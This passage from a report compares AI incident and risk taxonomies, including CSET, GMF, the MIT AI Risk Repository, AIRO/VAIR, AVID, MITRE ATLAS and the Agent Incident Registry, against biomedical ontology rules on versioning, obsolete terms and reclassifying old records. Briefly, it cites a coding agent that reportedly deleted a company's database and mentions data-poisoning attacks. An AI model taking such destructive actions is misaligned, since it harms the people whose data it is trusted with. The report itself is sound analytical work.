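| End user | Expert or amateur | No equivalent | No |

Some of these fields look interchangeable but record different things. Suppose a company's hiring software ranks applicants as the company expected, and the ranking disadvantages women. Annotators using the first edition would mark the incident "deliberate or expected", while those using the second would record that nobody designed the system to do harm. A researcher who joined the two fields into one series on intent would combine answers to different questions.

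The autonomy levels have nearly the same definitions in both editions, but the scale is easy to read backwards because level 3 means low autonomy.

The change to sectors could inflate counts, as staff who tick every harm would in the earlier example. For example, an AI system that a hospital bought from a software company might be assigned one sector under the first edition and two under the second.

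Annotators applied the category of psychological harm to 18 incidents under the first edition of CSET's taxonomy. The second edition does not include it among its three kinds of intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase suggested that a future edition might include it, but CSET has not published one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes ten harm categories from CSET's taxonomy and adds three of its own, including psychological harm. To build a long time series, a researcher would have to check whether MIT's category covers the same events as CSET's old one.

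### What happened to the old annotations

CSET left the first edition's annotations in place. In July 2023, Hoffmann and Frase counted 100 of them. In August 2026, AIID's page for that edition still showed 100 answers to the question about near misses: 41 incidents in which harm occurred, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases. Neither that page nor Hoffmann and Frase's report contains a mapping from the old categories to the new ones.

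Leaving the old annotations alone was reasonable. The two editions have separate names and fields, so the old annotations kept their meaning when CSET rewrote the definitions. Preserving meaning in this way is the main aim of the OBO Foundry's rule on stable meaning.

CSET and AIID did not, however, mark the first edition as obsolete the way biomedical developers would. AIID has dropped it from the list of taxonomies, but its page remains online with no warning and no pointer to its successor. The introduction on that page describes the second edition, including its two independent annotators and its quality checks. A visitor could easily mistake the 2021 labels for the current ones, or assume they went through the later review process.

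Researchers may still be able to link the editions. Each annotation in the second edition includes AIID's incident number, so anyone with a copy of the database can look for incidents labeled in both editions. Those incidents would show how answers changed, as the doubly coded death certificates did, but there are too few of them for reliable comparability ratios. None of the first edition's harm types reached 20 incidents, the minimum that Anderson and colleagues generally required for causes of death. With only 100 records, it would make more sense to reclassify all of them.

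### A taxonomy that nobody maintains

CSET states in its GitHub repository that it developed the taxonomy and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and that it has stopped annotating. The team still answers questions. In September 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted only 214 incidents with CSET classifications in AIID.

CSET doesn't explain the difference. Most likely, some incidents had not completed the review or had not reached AIID's website. Annotation had already ended by the time of the count, so later additions can't be the cause. The charts available in August 2026 also suggest a total below 300. They contain 268 sector labels, and an incident can have several, so at most 268 incidents have a sector label. The 100 annotations from the first edition are a separate set, so adding them to either figure could count some incidents twice. A researcher who needs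 an exact number should count the incidents in a dated copy of the database.

Whichever figure is right, coverage is now low. 300 incidents would be a quarter of the 1,200 entries that a study described earlier drew from AIID. The unlabelled incidents are also not a random selection, because CSET's team cannot have labelled any that happened after June 2024. A chart of CSET's harm categories by year would therefore fall to zero, which a careless reader might mistake for a real decline in harm. AIID's list of taxonomies doesn't show that CSET has stopped labelling, and the charts page still describes which levels of autonomy CSET is "currently" annotating.

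The existing labels are as accurate as they were when they were applied. A researcher studying incidents from before 2024 can use them much as a biologist uses an archived release of GO. If nobody edits a taxonomy, new definitions can't change what its labels mean. Problems arise when someone finds a mistake or a case that the definitions don't cover.

The annotation instructions contain mistakes. One field in the second edition records whether developers or researchers tested a system in operational conditions. According to the definition AIID displayed in 2024, annotators should answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions, and also "no" if it took place in controlled conditions. The annotators probably understood what CSET meant, but a new volunteer would have to guess. Other instructions refer to "field 2.1.1" or "3.5", although the fields on that page have no numbers.

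Anyone could try to resume the work using CSET's July 2023 annotation guide (CSET, 2023). They would first need to relabel a sample of CSET's incidents to check whether they apply the categories as CSET did. The team had been working for a year by July 2023, and it developed its definitions and examples by repeatedly revising them. The repository has no formal releases, so a user can't tell from it which wording an early annotator followed. A successor would also have to decide whether to design the measures of harm severity and spread that Hoffmann and Frase planned to add.

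### Goals, methods and failures

GMF's annotators try to establish why a system failed, which news reports rarely explain. Its three linked parts, ordered from easiest to hardest to determine, cover the system's goal, its methods and technologies, and the technical causes of the failure. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, demonstrate the process with an incident in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

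The annotator takes the goal, translation, directly from the reports, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as one about gender bias in Google Translate, to see which technologies other annotators recorded. Using that information and expert knowledge of translation software, the annotator chooses "neural network" and "distributional learning", a way of learning what words mean from the words that appear near them. The annotator then searches by both goal and technologies and identifies two possible causes, biased data and too little training data in some Arabic dialects.

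Since much of this is inference, annotators mark every label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. They attach the passages that support it and can add comments explaining their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential. Counts that ignore this distinction can mislead. In the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, annotators have recorded convolutional neural networks, a technology used mainly to analyse images, as known in 47 incidents and potential in 39. Reporting a total of 86 incidents would treat the 39 potential labels as known.

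Of the taxonomies in AIID, GMF comes closest to the Gene Ontology's practice of attaching evidence to every annotation. The saved passages and comments should make later revisions easier. If a court filing shows which model a company used, an editor can check the original reasoning and change "potential" to "known". If the editors split a category, they can start with the saved passages instead of rereading every report.

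Relying on earlier incidents can mislead annotators when an earlier label is wrong or was right only for older technology. For example, if most past image recognition incidents involved convolutional networks, an annotator may assume that a newer system uses one too.

Pittaras and McGregor had applied the GMF taxonomy to 12.4% of AIID incidents by early 2023. By September 2024, the total was 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. That is still the best figure for GMF coverage, because in July 2026 AIID's GMF page gave counts for the most common labels but no overall total. Annotations from a taxonomy developed at MIT covered 988 AIID incidents that month.

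GMF has a named maintainer, Nikiforos Pittaras, and classifying each incident takes little time. Annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes when they had to create new labels, but three to five when suitable ones existed. At those speeds, one expert could have classified the remaining 560 or so incidents in roughly 30 to 280 hours. Pittaras and McGregor expected most of the work to approach the faster rate as labels were added, and they planned to invite outside volunteers.

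In many deepfake incidents, the software works as its user intends, so there is no technical failure for GMF to classify. Paeth and colleagues conclude that annotators can leave such incidents out. But a missing label can then mean either that GMF doesn't apply or that nobody has looked. Unless annotators record which incidents they have reviewed and excluded, users can't calculate what share of the relevant incidents GMF covers.

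### How a list of technologies ages

Pittaras and McGregor let annotators create new labels as needed, so incidents involving transformers didn't have to go under "other", as they would have in the fixed taxonomy mentioned earlier.

Older records still need checking, though. If an annotator added the label "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2025 for chatbots that look up documents before they answer, earlier records of such chatbots would keep their other labels until someone reviewed them.

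A label can also become too common to be useful. "Transformer" would have picked out a small and unusual group of incidents in 2018, but in 2026 it would describe almost all incidents with chatbots and coding assistants, so it wouldn't help explain why one chatbot failed and another didn't.

GMF's labels reflect the incidents annotators happened to reach. Four of its five most common known technologies analyse images, and autonomous driving (37 incidents) is a far more common goal than chatbots (18). These counts are a poor guide to AI incidents in 2026. AIID's own editors now have standard terms for AI agents, coding assistants and voice cloning.

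Pittaras and McGregor began with a flat list and left a hierarchy for later, which makes ageing labels harder to handle. In the translation example, the annotator chose "neural network". Other incidents are labelled "convolutional neural network" or "transformer", both types of neural network. Without recorded links between these labels, a search for the general term misses incidents labelled only with a specific one. GO's hierarchy records such links, so curators can add specific terms while keeping long-run counts for the broad term consistent.

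### AIID's policy on taxonomies

On 30 May 2025, eleven months after CSET stopped annotating, the AI Incident Database's operators set out seven principles for new taxonomies in the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025). Several concern quality. Contributors should have relevant expertise, document how they developed their categories, write definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and avoid political bias or promoting a product. The other principles concern upkeep and compatibility, and have close biomedical counterparts.

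| AIID's policy | Biomedical rule or practice | What AIID's policy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Categories have unique identifiers | An identifier is permanent, and its meaning may not substantially change | Any promise that identifiers or meanings will last |
| A machine-readable version exists | Developers publish dated releases and never alter them | Releases, and a record of which one each annotator used |
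| AIID prefers contributors who intend to maintain the taxonomy | Each ontology has a named contact, who should find a successor | A required contact and a plan for when contributors leave |
| AIID prefers contributors who will classify new incidents | GO's curators review existing annotations when terms change | Any duty to review old annotations or announce that work has stopped |
| The taxonomy should not substantially duplicate another | Developers borrow terms from the ontology that owns them | A procedure for borrowing |
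| Ideally, someone could map it to other major taxonomies | Developers record cross-references and replacements | Any requirement to publish a mapping |
| No clause | Developers flag obsolete terms and keep their definitions | Obsoletion |
| No clause | Developers announce major changes at least seven days ahead | Notice of changes |

Most of the gaps exist because AIID's policy applies only when a taxonomy is admitted, while the OBO Foundry's principles continue to apply after an ontology has joined. A contributor could satisfy every clause in AIID's policy, then rewrite all the definitions a year later under the same identifiers without breaking any of its rules.

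The clauses on maintenance are also only preferences. CSET would have met them in 2023, when its team was annotating incidents and planning new features. A stated intention to continue is useful, but it leaves open what AIID should do if the money or staff run out.

Users may also have trouble finding the policy. It is on AIID's staging site, a test version of the website, and the main site's menus did not link to it in August and September 2026. It is therefore unclear how strictly AIID applies the policy.

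AIID's editors follow stricter rules for their own material. Atherton and McGregor's guide has a version number, a date, a summary of changes and a request that anyone citing it name the version. When editors merge two entries in the shared list of organisations, systems and affected groups, the retired identifier redirects to the surviving one. The guide doesn't extend these practices to the CSET or GMF taxonomies.

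The merge tool works well for two spellings of one company's name but is riskier for categories. It rewrites every reference to the retired entry, and editors can't undo this through the ordinary interface. For example, the guide recommends "transit systems" over "public transit systems" when ownership is irrelevant or mixed. If someone merged the second term into the first, each affected incident would still have a true label, but the tags would no longer show that a system was public. Editors could keep that information by marking the old term obsolete instead of merging it.

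Better upkeep would need money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and argues that charitable grants are poorly suited to maintenance. AIID is instead seeking sponsors among companies that sell risk and compliance services, who would receive direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship could pay for routine annotation, but given its principle of neutrality, AIID would need to keep sponsors' commercial interests from influencing the categories.

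### "Issues" and "hazards"

AIID's editors call harm that hasn't happened yet an "issue", while the OECD calls it a "hazard". In 2024 Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term because people who work on product safety already use it. They announced that AIID would harmonise its issues with the OECD's hazards.

The change from "issue" to "hazard" is incomplete. The taxonomy policy of May 2025 refers to "incidents or hazards", but the guide of October 2026 still defines an "AI issue" and tells editors to choose "Issue" for a report about a hazard. Renaming the category would be easy, but the two categories have different boundaries, which is a harder problem. CSET also uses "issue" in its own way, which complicates the change further.

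Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle, which shows where the boundaries fall. The OECD column uses AIM's definitions, in which an incident has caused harm and a hazard could plausibly cause it.

| What happens | AIID | CSET | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car runs the light and injures a pedestrian | Incident | Harm event | Incident |
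| The car runs the light and the pedestrian jumps clear | Incident (near harm) | Near miss, a type of harm issue | Hazard |
| Engineers discover the fault before the car goes on sale | Issue | Harm issue | Hazard |

AIID, CSET and the OECD classify the injury the same way but differ on the narrow escape, which is an incident for AIID, an issue for CSET and a hazard for the OECD. If AIID's editors only replaced the word "issue" with "hazard", AIID and the OECD's AIM would appear to use the same scheme, but AIID would still count narrow escapes as incidents and AIM would not. An accurate mapping would record that AIID's "issue" is narrower than the OECD's "hazard". AIID could also label narrow escapes separately within its incidents, so that researchers could count them as hazards when comparing the two databases.

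## How do the other AI incident and risk taxonomies compare?

Several groups outside AIID maintain taxonomies of AI risks, harms and attacks, and some follow parts of the biomedical rules more closely than CSET did. The MIT AI Risk Repository has dated versions, two ontologies from Dublin have permanent web addresses and record a source for their definitions, and the Agent Incident Registry never reassigns a record's number. But few of these groups describe what they do with withdrawn terms, and only the OECD reports re-annotating a whole database.

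### Four versions of the MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risk categories from published taxonomies rather than incidents. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that different groups use the same word for different problems. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal data it was trained on or to people's freedom from government surveillance.

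By March 2026 the team had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, which it classifies under two taxonomies of its own. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "false or misleading information".

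The team has released four versions, which MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists with their dates:

| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 | 24 |

This log is more than most AI taxonomies offer, but it isn't precise enough to reconstruct an earlier version. The document counts add up correctly to 74, but the risk counts add up to about 1,870, roughly 150 more than the actual total. The team may have rounded up or removed some entries, but the log doesn't show which. The same announcement gives Version 4's total as over 1,700 risks, but further down it describes the repository as having over 1,600 risks from 65 documents, which were the totals for Version 3. A frozen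 copy of each version, which the OBO Foundry requires its members to keep, would remove the doubt. Slattery and colleagues mention version numbers and dates but no frozen copies.

The team kept a much better record of how it first built the Domain Taxonomy. It began with an existing taxonomy of language model risks that had six broad areas. One researcher used it to classify 100 risks, revised the categories that didn't work, tried another 100, and then classified the remaining 577. A supplementary note lists the changes and the reasons for them. For example, the team split a subcategory about AI systems pursuing their own goals because it mixed how a system behaves with what it can do. The part about what a system can do became "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

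Even this record has gaps. The second draft had a subcategory for lethal autonomous weapons, which is missing from the third draft without explanation. These weapons now fall under a subdomain that also covers cyberattacks. The change came before the first release, so no outside user had records that depended on the old subcategory. A larger gap is that the note stops at Version 1, which had 23 subdomains, and omits the one the team added later.

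In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Repository team planned to publish quarterly updates during 2025, including any changes to definitions (*Repository Updates*, 2024). It published two that year, and the announcement of the second describes nine new documents but no revised definitions. Slattery and colleagues now describe a cycle of two reviews a year. They also promise to state on the website if the repository becomes a static archive, and a similar promise would have helped users of CSET's taxonomy.

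### A new subdomain and the older documents

The subdomain added in April 2025, "multi-agent risks", covers harm from AI systems interacting with one another. The systems may work against each other, collude, or fail to coordinate even though they have the same goal. Slattery and colleagues illustrate failed coordination with an experiment that combined driving models trained on American and Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles. The models blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

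When a category is added, existing records that belong in it could be anywhere in the database, as described earlier for "environmental harm". Slattery and colleagues list which subdomains each document covers, and the pattern suggests that nobody rechecked the earlier documents after a category was added.

| Documents | Number classified | Number with multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|
| In Versions 1 and 2, before the subdomain existed | 54 | 0 |
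| Added in Versions 3 and 4 | 18 | 5 |

Slattery and colleagues don't say whether they recoded the older risks after adding the multi-agent code. A count of exactly zero among the 54 older documents is what one would expect if they had applied the new code only to new documents. The older documents may instead have had little to say about multi-agent systems, which attracted more attention in 2025 than in earlier years, but two of the five documents with multi-agent risks date from 2024.

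They report that only 7% of documents (5 of 72) cover multi-agent risks and suggest that future taxonomies should pay the subject more attention. If nobody checked the first 54 documents for these risks, the only meaningful figure is 5 of 18, or 28%. That would be close to the 27% of all documents that cover governance failure and well above the 3% that cover AI welfare.

The team could check the older entries quickly because the database keeps a quotation and page number for each risk. They could search for words such as "collusion" and "multiple agents" and reread the matches without finding the original documents again.

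Annotators' habits could also affect comparisons between versions. Since Version 2, one researcher has extracted and classified all the risks in each update and discussed unclear cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether people outside the team would classify risks the same way.

### Numbers that change their meaning

Each subdomain has a number, which looks like an identifier but only gives its position in a list. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. In June 2026 the two were the other way round on the repository's website, in MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

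The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses the same category order as the paper. Its *MIT* page listed 193 incidents under 4.3, fraud, in July 2026. A researcher who matched AIID's category numbers to the website's list would misclassify those incidents as cyberattacks and weapons incidents.

Matching by label would work for fraud but fail for the other subdomain, which is "weapon development" in the paper and "weapons development" on the website. A program looking for identical text would miss the match unless someone had programmed it to ignore such differences. Permanent codes that carry no meaning, like those in the Gene Ontology, would solve both problems, because the owners could reorder the list and correct the labels without breaking any matches.

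Some definitions also differ between the website and the paper in ways that might matter. In the Causal Taxonomy, an annotator can choose "other" as the entity responsible for a risk. The website defines this as some other reason or an ambiguous one, while the paper's definition also includes risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI systems. If a driver trusts a driver-assistance system too much and crashes, an annotator could reasonably choose "other" under the paper's definition, but would probably have to decide between the human and the AI under the website's.

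Another definition reverses cause and effect between the website and the paper. On the website, an AI system's misaligned behaviour may result from its use of dangerous capabilities such as deception, while in the paper, misaligned behaviour may lead the system to use them. The difference probably wouldn't change how annotators classify many incidents, but a user can't tell which wording is current.

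### AIID's copy has 23 subdomains

AIID's page for the MIT taxonomy describes 23 subdomains, while the repository has those 23 plus multi-agent risks. In July 2026, AIID's copy was therefore more than a year behind its source.

The AIID page has no version number. It warns that its description is provisional, but users can only tell how old the copy is by noticing which subdomain is missing. Ontologies that borrow terms have the same weakness. AIID could at least label the copy "Version 2", so that users would know which version they were reading even if nobody had time to update it.

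The missing multi-agent subdomain matters because the MIT labels cover far more of AIID than CSET's or GMF's do. Software assigned the MIT labels to 988 incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIID had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, so the labels cover up to 72% of the database. If two companies' trading agents reacted to each other and caused losses, the incident would have to go under another subdomain, most likely "lack of capability or robustness", which is already the largest, with 253 incidents. Nobody could then use the MIT labels to count multi-agent incidents in AIID, although the taxonomy has a category for them.

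Borrowing a taxonomy for a new purpose can also make some of its fields less useful. In the repository, 62% of the classified risks occur after deployment. In AIID the figure is 97% (958 of 988), because most AI systems have to be in use before they can harm anyone. A field that records whether harm occurs before or after deployment therefore helps to sort predicted risks, but it separates very few incidents from the rest.

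### Following a law through seven texts

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two machine-readable vocabularies for describing AI systems and risks under the EU's AI Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 narrower concepts, including 118 purposes for which people use AI and 44 sources of risk. The four researchers, at Trinity College Dublin, began in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. Their work was harder because the Act kept changing until it reached its final form in 2024.

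One of AIRO's test cases is Uber's use of face recognition to check drivers' identities. If the software failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver could lose both their contract and their licence to work, and the failures particularly affected ethnic minorities. AIRO links the system to its purpose, the people it affects and its risks. It then links each risk to its consequence (the direct outcome) and to the impact on individuals or society. Roughly, a failed match is the risk, the end of the contract is the consequence, and the driver's lost livelihood is the impact. If a taxonomy had only a single "harm" field, each annotator would have to decide which of these to record.

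The team worked through seven texts of the Act:

1. the European Commission's proposal (April 2021)
2. a consolidated text from the French presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate (June 2022)
3. the Council's agreed position under the Czech presidency (November 2022)
4. the European Parliament's position (June 2023)
5. the provisional agreement between the institutions (February 2024)
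6. a corrected text (April 2024)
7. the final text (July 2024).

International standards changed over the same period. The team used them to define concepts that the Act does not, and linked the definitions to their sources. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced its 2009 risk management vocabulary in 2022, the team had to update those links but not AIRO's design.

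The sources sometimes conflicted. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be a good effect, while the Act covers only harm. Golpayegani and colleagues combined ISO's idea of uncertainty with the Act's focus on harm, but this added another definition of "risk".

### A small core and a larger vocabulary

At first the team put every concept in one ontology, which became harder to manage and reuse as it grew. They also noticed that the general concepts stayed almost the same from one version of the Act to the next, while new specific ones kept appearing. They therefore moved the specific concepts into VAIR and left the general ones in AIRO. Someone building an ontology for medical AI, for example, can now use AIRO's concepts of purpose, risk and impact without importing a long list of purposes unrelated to medicine.

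An incident database could divide its taxonomy in the same way, with a dozen broad categories that rarely change, for long-run counts, and a longer list of specific ones that its editors revise every few months. As long as each specific category belongs to one broad category, the broad counts would stay comparable when the editors revise the list.

Golpayegani and colleagues didn't release a version for each text of the Act because they wanted a stable first release that matched the final law, and saw no need to model its legislative history. Their changes are all in the edit history of a public GitHub repository, which the OBO Foundry's rules allow. But the team had described early versions of both ontologies in earlier papers, and other researchers cited them. Anyone who built on an early version would have to search the edit history for it instead of going straight to a dated release.

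VAIR's treatment of abandoned purposes is a useful model for incident databases. The team had taken purposes from earlier texts of the Act, but legislators dropped some of them from the list of high-risk AI uses during the negotiations. The team kept these in VAIR to make the vocabulary more comprehensive.

Suppose an early text of the Act had listed "assessing insurance claims" and the final text had left it out. The purpose's legal status would have changed, but companies would still use AI to assess claims, so the term would still describe something real and any record annotated with it would still be correct. It therefore helps to keep what a system does separate from how the law treats it, just as an incident database can keep an event separate from a judgement about it. Users still need to know the legal status. Golpayegani and colleagues don't describe a way to mark purposes the Act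 no longer lists, but a dated field would be enough.

AIRO and VAIR will have to keep up with further changes in the law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the Act allows for later changes to its list of high-risk uses. Official European standards that will help to interpret the Act were already overdue when Golpayegani and colleagues wrote. AIRO and VAIR now have a stable release, so users will be able to see whether the next legal changes lead to a new one.

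### Entering a shared vocabulary

The Data Privacy Vocabulary also includes concepts from AIRO and VAIR. This machine-readable vocabulary originally described how organisations handle personal data. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has maintained it since 2019. Golpayegani and colleagues noticed that some of their concepts overlapped with the group's, and asked whether the vocabulary should cover AI.

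The group agreed to widen its scope and reorganised the vocabulary into separate modules, called extensions. The team then proposed concepts from AIRO and VAIR, and members had to accept both the concepts and their place in the larger vocabulary. As a result, the group created extensions for AI and the AI Act and added to the existing ones for technology and risk. This was the first time it had incorporated a major resource developed by outsiders.

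The arrangement protects the concepts if the original team moves on. AIRO and VAIR were funded by research grants, which end, while the W3C group has many contributors and does maintenance on a regular cycle. CSET's taxonomy has no equivalent arrangement. As part of the group's consensus process, people who hadn't written the concepts also reviewed them.

The disadvantage is duplication. AIRO and VAIR are still available separately, at different web addresses from the extensions, so a concept that appears in both places can have two identifiers, and someone has to keep its two definitions consistent. Golpayegani and colleagues defend the separate versions because they are smaller and simpler to reuse. So far, most users seem to agree. Of 63 studies that cited the first paper on AIRO, 22 reused the ontology, while only two studies reused it through the Data Privacy Vocabulary.

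That is good uptake for a research ontology, and IBM's researchers are among those who have adopted AIRO. But most citations of both papers mention them only as background or related work. The team tested the ontologies on one invented system and two cases from AIAAIC, and acknowledges that this evaluation was limited. The evaluation didn't measure whether independent annotators would describe the same incident in the same way, which permanent addresses and sourced definitions can't show.

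### The OECD and AIAAIC

The OECD has built its vocabulary in stages, starting with a framework that classifies AI systems along five dimensions, including economic context and the task a system performs. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, the OECD then defined incidents and hazards in 2024 and proposed a common framework for reporting incidents in 2025.

A reporting framework sets out which facts a report should contain. This could make records from different countries easier to compare without forcing everyone to adopt one taxonomy. But a framework wouldn't be enough by itself, because if two regulators fill in "type of harm" from different lists, their counts won't be comparable.

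The OECD is using software to re-annotate the older records in its monitor, AIM, but AIAAIC relies on people. AIAAIC's repository has more than 2,200 incidents, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. If each record took ten minutes, as assumed earlier for the Gene Ontology, one person would need about 370 hours to re-annotate them all.

AIAAIC's editors annotate sectors, technologies, purposes and impacts, and publish definitions of these on its website. In 2024, Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a harm taxonomy that extends this scheme with 9 types of harm and 69 subtypes. Golpayegani and Pandit helped write this taxonomy for annotating incidents, and have also worked on an ontology for describing risks.

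Having 69 subtypes makes the taxonomy more informative but leaves fewer incidents in each subtype. If AIAAIC's editors gave each of 2,200 incidents one subtype, the average subtype would have about 32 incidents. Spread over several years, that is too few to show a trend, and many subtypes would be too small for a comparability ratio. Editors using such a detailed taxonomy would do best to publish trends only for the nine main types.

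Slattery and colleagues included the harm taxonomy in the MIT repository, so the two can be compared. The harm taxonomy's categories fall under 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains, and none fall under MIT's domain for AI safety and system failures. This makes sense for a taxonomy of harms, because a system failure is a cause of harm. The repository provides the same information for the other documents, and the typical one covers 8 subdomains. The repository therefore partly shows how dozens of taxonomies relate to one another. But the team assigned each risk to a single subdomain and didn't record whether the risk and the subdomain had the same meaning or whether one was broader.

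### Two vocabularies from computer security

Security researchers have long used shared catalogues of software flaws and attacks, and two of the AI taxonomies follow that tradition. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance develops the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which records weaknesses in AI systems. In one AVID report, software that judges whether a text is positive or negative gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", depending on the country.

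AVID's editors classify entries by risk, under security, ethics and performance, and by the stage of development at which the risk arises. The categories have codes, such as E0100 for bias or discrimination and E0101 for group fairness, both of which appear in the report about films. A code is more reliable than a label, and Golpayegani and colleagues also praise AVID for publishing a formal schema that software can check. But the codes seem to reflect the hierarchy, with E0101 as a subdivision of E0100. If the editors later moved group fairness to another branch, they would have to change its code or keep a misleading one. Cimino advised against meaningful identifiers in medical vocabularies for this reason.

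The AVID database is small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, the latest from 2025. They conclude that the project is still active, though not continuously. With so few records, AVID's editors could review them all by hand after a change to the taxonomy.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems, such as corrupting the data from which a model learns. MITRE, an American non-profit, modelled it on its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Categories of attack methods should change less over time than categories of harm, because whether someone corrupted a dataset doesn't depend on social norms. Counts of attacks can still differ widely. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis that used a dataset based on ATLAS and recorded 500 attacks, and another that found 89 real-world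 attack scenarios in ATLAS and AIID. Both figures may be right, but the analyses clearly counted different things, so a reader can't treat the larger figure as an update of the smaller.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or a company's files to carry out tasks. By September 2026 it had 487 records. Its maintainers have taken two ideas from the security catalogues. They give each record a permanent number that they never reuse, such as AIR-2025-0061 for a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's database. They also keep the number separate from the classification, so they can reclassify a record without renumbering it.

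The maintainers handle mistakes much as biomedical ontologies handle obsolete terms. Two records turned out to be borderline cases, which they now tag as not involving AI. They left both in the registry under their original numbers, so anyone who cited one can still find it and see its status. They also merged 115 duplicates among the 602 candidates they first collected, and kept a list of which candidate went into which record.

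The maintainers classify the type of failure using a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP's ten categories for AI agents include "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Cascading Failures". The registry uses a versioned set of rules to match its records to these categories. Of the 487 records, 451 have at least one category. The maintainers mark the other 36 as out of scope, mainly because they involve errors in perception or planning by physical systems, which OWASP's list doesn't cover.

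Marking records this way is a simple improvement on GMF's ambiguous blanks, because users can see that someone looked at all 487 records and calculate that the borrowed list fits 93% of them.

Borrowing also has a drawback, because the registry's maintainers don't control the list. OWASP published it in December 2025 as a top ten for 2026, and a later edition might add, drop or reorder categories. The codes run from ASI01 to ASI10, so a new edition could give an old code a new meaning. The maintainers have prepared for this better than most, since they version their rules and record a reason for each assignment. The rules alone determined the categories for 175 records, so software could reassign those under revised rules. The other 276 records each have at least one category that a person chose or a deliberate exception to the rules, so someone would need to check them.

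The registry's weaknesses have more to do with how it is staffed and run than with its format. One curator made or settled all the initial labels. A second person reviewed them but could see the curator's answers, so the maintainers can't calculate inter-annotator agreement. The maintainers' employer sells security products for AI agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running in September 2026.

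### The taxonomies against the biomedical rules

In the table below, a dash means that the accounts cited above don't cover the point. The owner may still have a practice.

| Taxonomy | Owner and format | Identifiers for terms | Releases and log of changes | Withdrawn terms | Old records after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Biomedical rule or practice* | Named contact; machine-readable file | Permanent, with a stable meaning | Dated releases that nobody alters | Flagged, with the definition kept and a pointer to a replacement | Curators review them |
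| CSET | Research centre that stopped annotating in 2024; web page and guide | Field names, separate for each edition | Two editions with no mapping between them | First edition online without a warning | Left under the first edition |
| GMF | Named maintainer; web page | Labels | — | — | Saved evidence would help a review |
| MIT | Two universities; spreadsheet | Numbers that differ between the paper and the website | Four dated versions; the log mainly covers new documents | One dropped from an early draft without explanation | Apparently not recoded for multi-agent risks |
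| AIRO and VAIR | University team, with a W3C group for the shared version; ontology files | Permanent web addresses | One stable release; drafts in the edit history | Purposes dropped from the Act stay in VAIR | Only three test cases |
| OECD (AIM) | Intergovernmental organisation; online database | — | Published method, which changed in November 2024 | — | Software is re-annotating them |
| AIAAIC | Independent project; definitions on its website | — | — | — | — |
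| AVID | Non-profit alliance; formal schema | Codes that seem to reflect the hierarchy | — | — | — |
| MITRE ATLAS | Non-profit organisation; online catalogue | — | — | — | — |
| Agent Incident Registry | Company researchers; data files and code | OWASP's codes; permanent numbers for records only | Frozen data and versioned matching rules | Borderline records stay, with a tag | Earlier labels kept and new ones added |

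The taxonomies with the most careful formats tend to have the fewest incidents attached. AIRO and VAIR come closest to a biomedical ontology, but their developers have published only three worked examples. AIM has thousands of records, which its owner is re-annotating, but there is much less public information about how it manages its terms. The Gene Ontology has both a careful format and many annotated records because one project maintains both the terms and the annotations, so its editors can see which records a change will affect. In AI, one group often designs the categories and another applies them, so changes can be slow to reach the records. For example, more than a year after the MIT taxonomy's owners added a subdomain, the database that uses the taxonomy most visibly still didn't have it.

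## Can language models make it cheap to reclassify old incidents?

A language model could probably reclassify every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) within a day. AIID had only 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in 2026, whereas the Gene Ontology's curators maintain more than 1.1 million annotations with experimental support. A program can reclassify the whole archive whenever the categories change. Checking the labels is the hard part, because using a different model or rewording the instructions can change the number of incidents in each category even if the taxonomy stays the same.

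### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker already uses a language model to classify AIID's incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) gives two reasons for building it. Incident reports may become too numerous for people to classify, and a program can apply a new taxonomy to incidents that people sorted under an old one.

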